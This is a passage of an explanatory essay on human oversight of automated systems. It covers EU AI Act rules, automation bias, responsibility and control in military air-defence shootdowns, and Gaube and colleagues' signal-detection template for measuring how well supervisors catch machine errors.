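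Companies do not have to comply with the rules for high-risk systems yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

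Neither the 2023 directive nor Article 14 specifies how many of the machine's errors a supervisor must catch. The directive comes closer because it requires realistic tests, but a weapon could pass them without anyone measuring how often its operators reject a wrong label. Article 14's reference to automation bias is welcome but weak, since Skitka's students often followed their aid even though they knew it could be wrong. The article also requires two people to separately confirm a match from some systems that identify people using biometric data, such as facial images. This requirement is more specific, but two people who examine the same poor image may make the same mistake.

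### Responsibility without control

Critics object that rules like these can make people responsible for errors they had no real chance to stop. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas this person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and found little reason to think that people could do what the policies asked of them. Green also worried that a promise of oversight would make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review.

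In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined accidents involving four of them. They concluded that automation had left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, militaries unintentionally set these operators up to fail. They consider rigorous training necessary but "not a panacea".

The Gettysburg case supports the objection. Investigators acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained him, but they still held him responsible for the decision to fire.

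Assigning responsibility still matters, however. If nobody in particular has to check the IFF equipment, each member of the watch may assume that someone else has done it. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when two people shared oversight of an AI hiring system. Removing responsibility from the operator would also not improve the display or the training.

The two positions are compatible if people are held responsible according to how much control they had. An operator can fairly be held responsible for ignoring good evidence when there was time to use it. The people who wrote Patriot's broad classification criteria, or left a battery without communications, had more control over whether the Tornado was shot down than anyone at the console. Vice Admiral Wikoff accepted some responsibility of this kind after the Gettysburg shootdown.

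Bode and Watts want international law to set minimum conditions for human control. Operators would have to understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice and abort an attack. These conditions are easier to check than "appropriate" judgement, but applying them to every shot could rule out the automatic fire that Hawley thinks necessary against a mass missile attack. Applying them only to the decision to switch on automatic mode would avoid that problem, but Bode and Watts want meaningful control over specific targeting decisions.

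### Measuring oversight

Gaube and colleagues propose examining an oversight arrangement by treating monitoring as a signal detection task and breaking the supervisor's job into parts. They ask whether the right information reaches the supervisor, whether the supervisor can notice it and interpret it correctly, whether the supervisor has the authority and skill to act, and whether there is an action that would work in the time available.

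These questions help match a remedy to a failure. A better display and more practice might have helped the Vincennes crew, who misread correct data, but not the missile operator who shot down Flight 752, whose data were apparently wrong.

Their template also covers people who never see individual decisions as they happen. Developers may watch for patterns of error over weeks, and compliance officers may order changes. An operator who sees a suspicious track can report it to people with the time and authority to fix the cause. The false tracks that Patriot crews saw before the 2003 war needed this slower kind of oversight, because soldiers at the console could not repair the radar or rewrite the software.

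Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find unclear responsibilities and missing support, but they did not test whether supervisors then caught more errors. They acknowledge that it is hard to test whether oversight meets legal requirements, partly because regulators' criteria are difficult to turn into measures. The ratio Ghanem proposed in 2026 for a checker's independence would provide one such measure. Calculating it requires a collection of the machine's real mistakes, which may take years to gather if the machine seldom errs.
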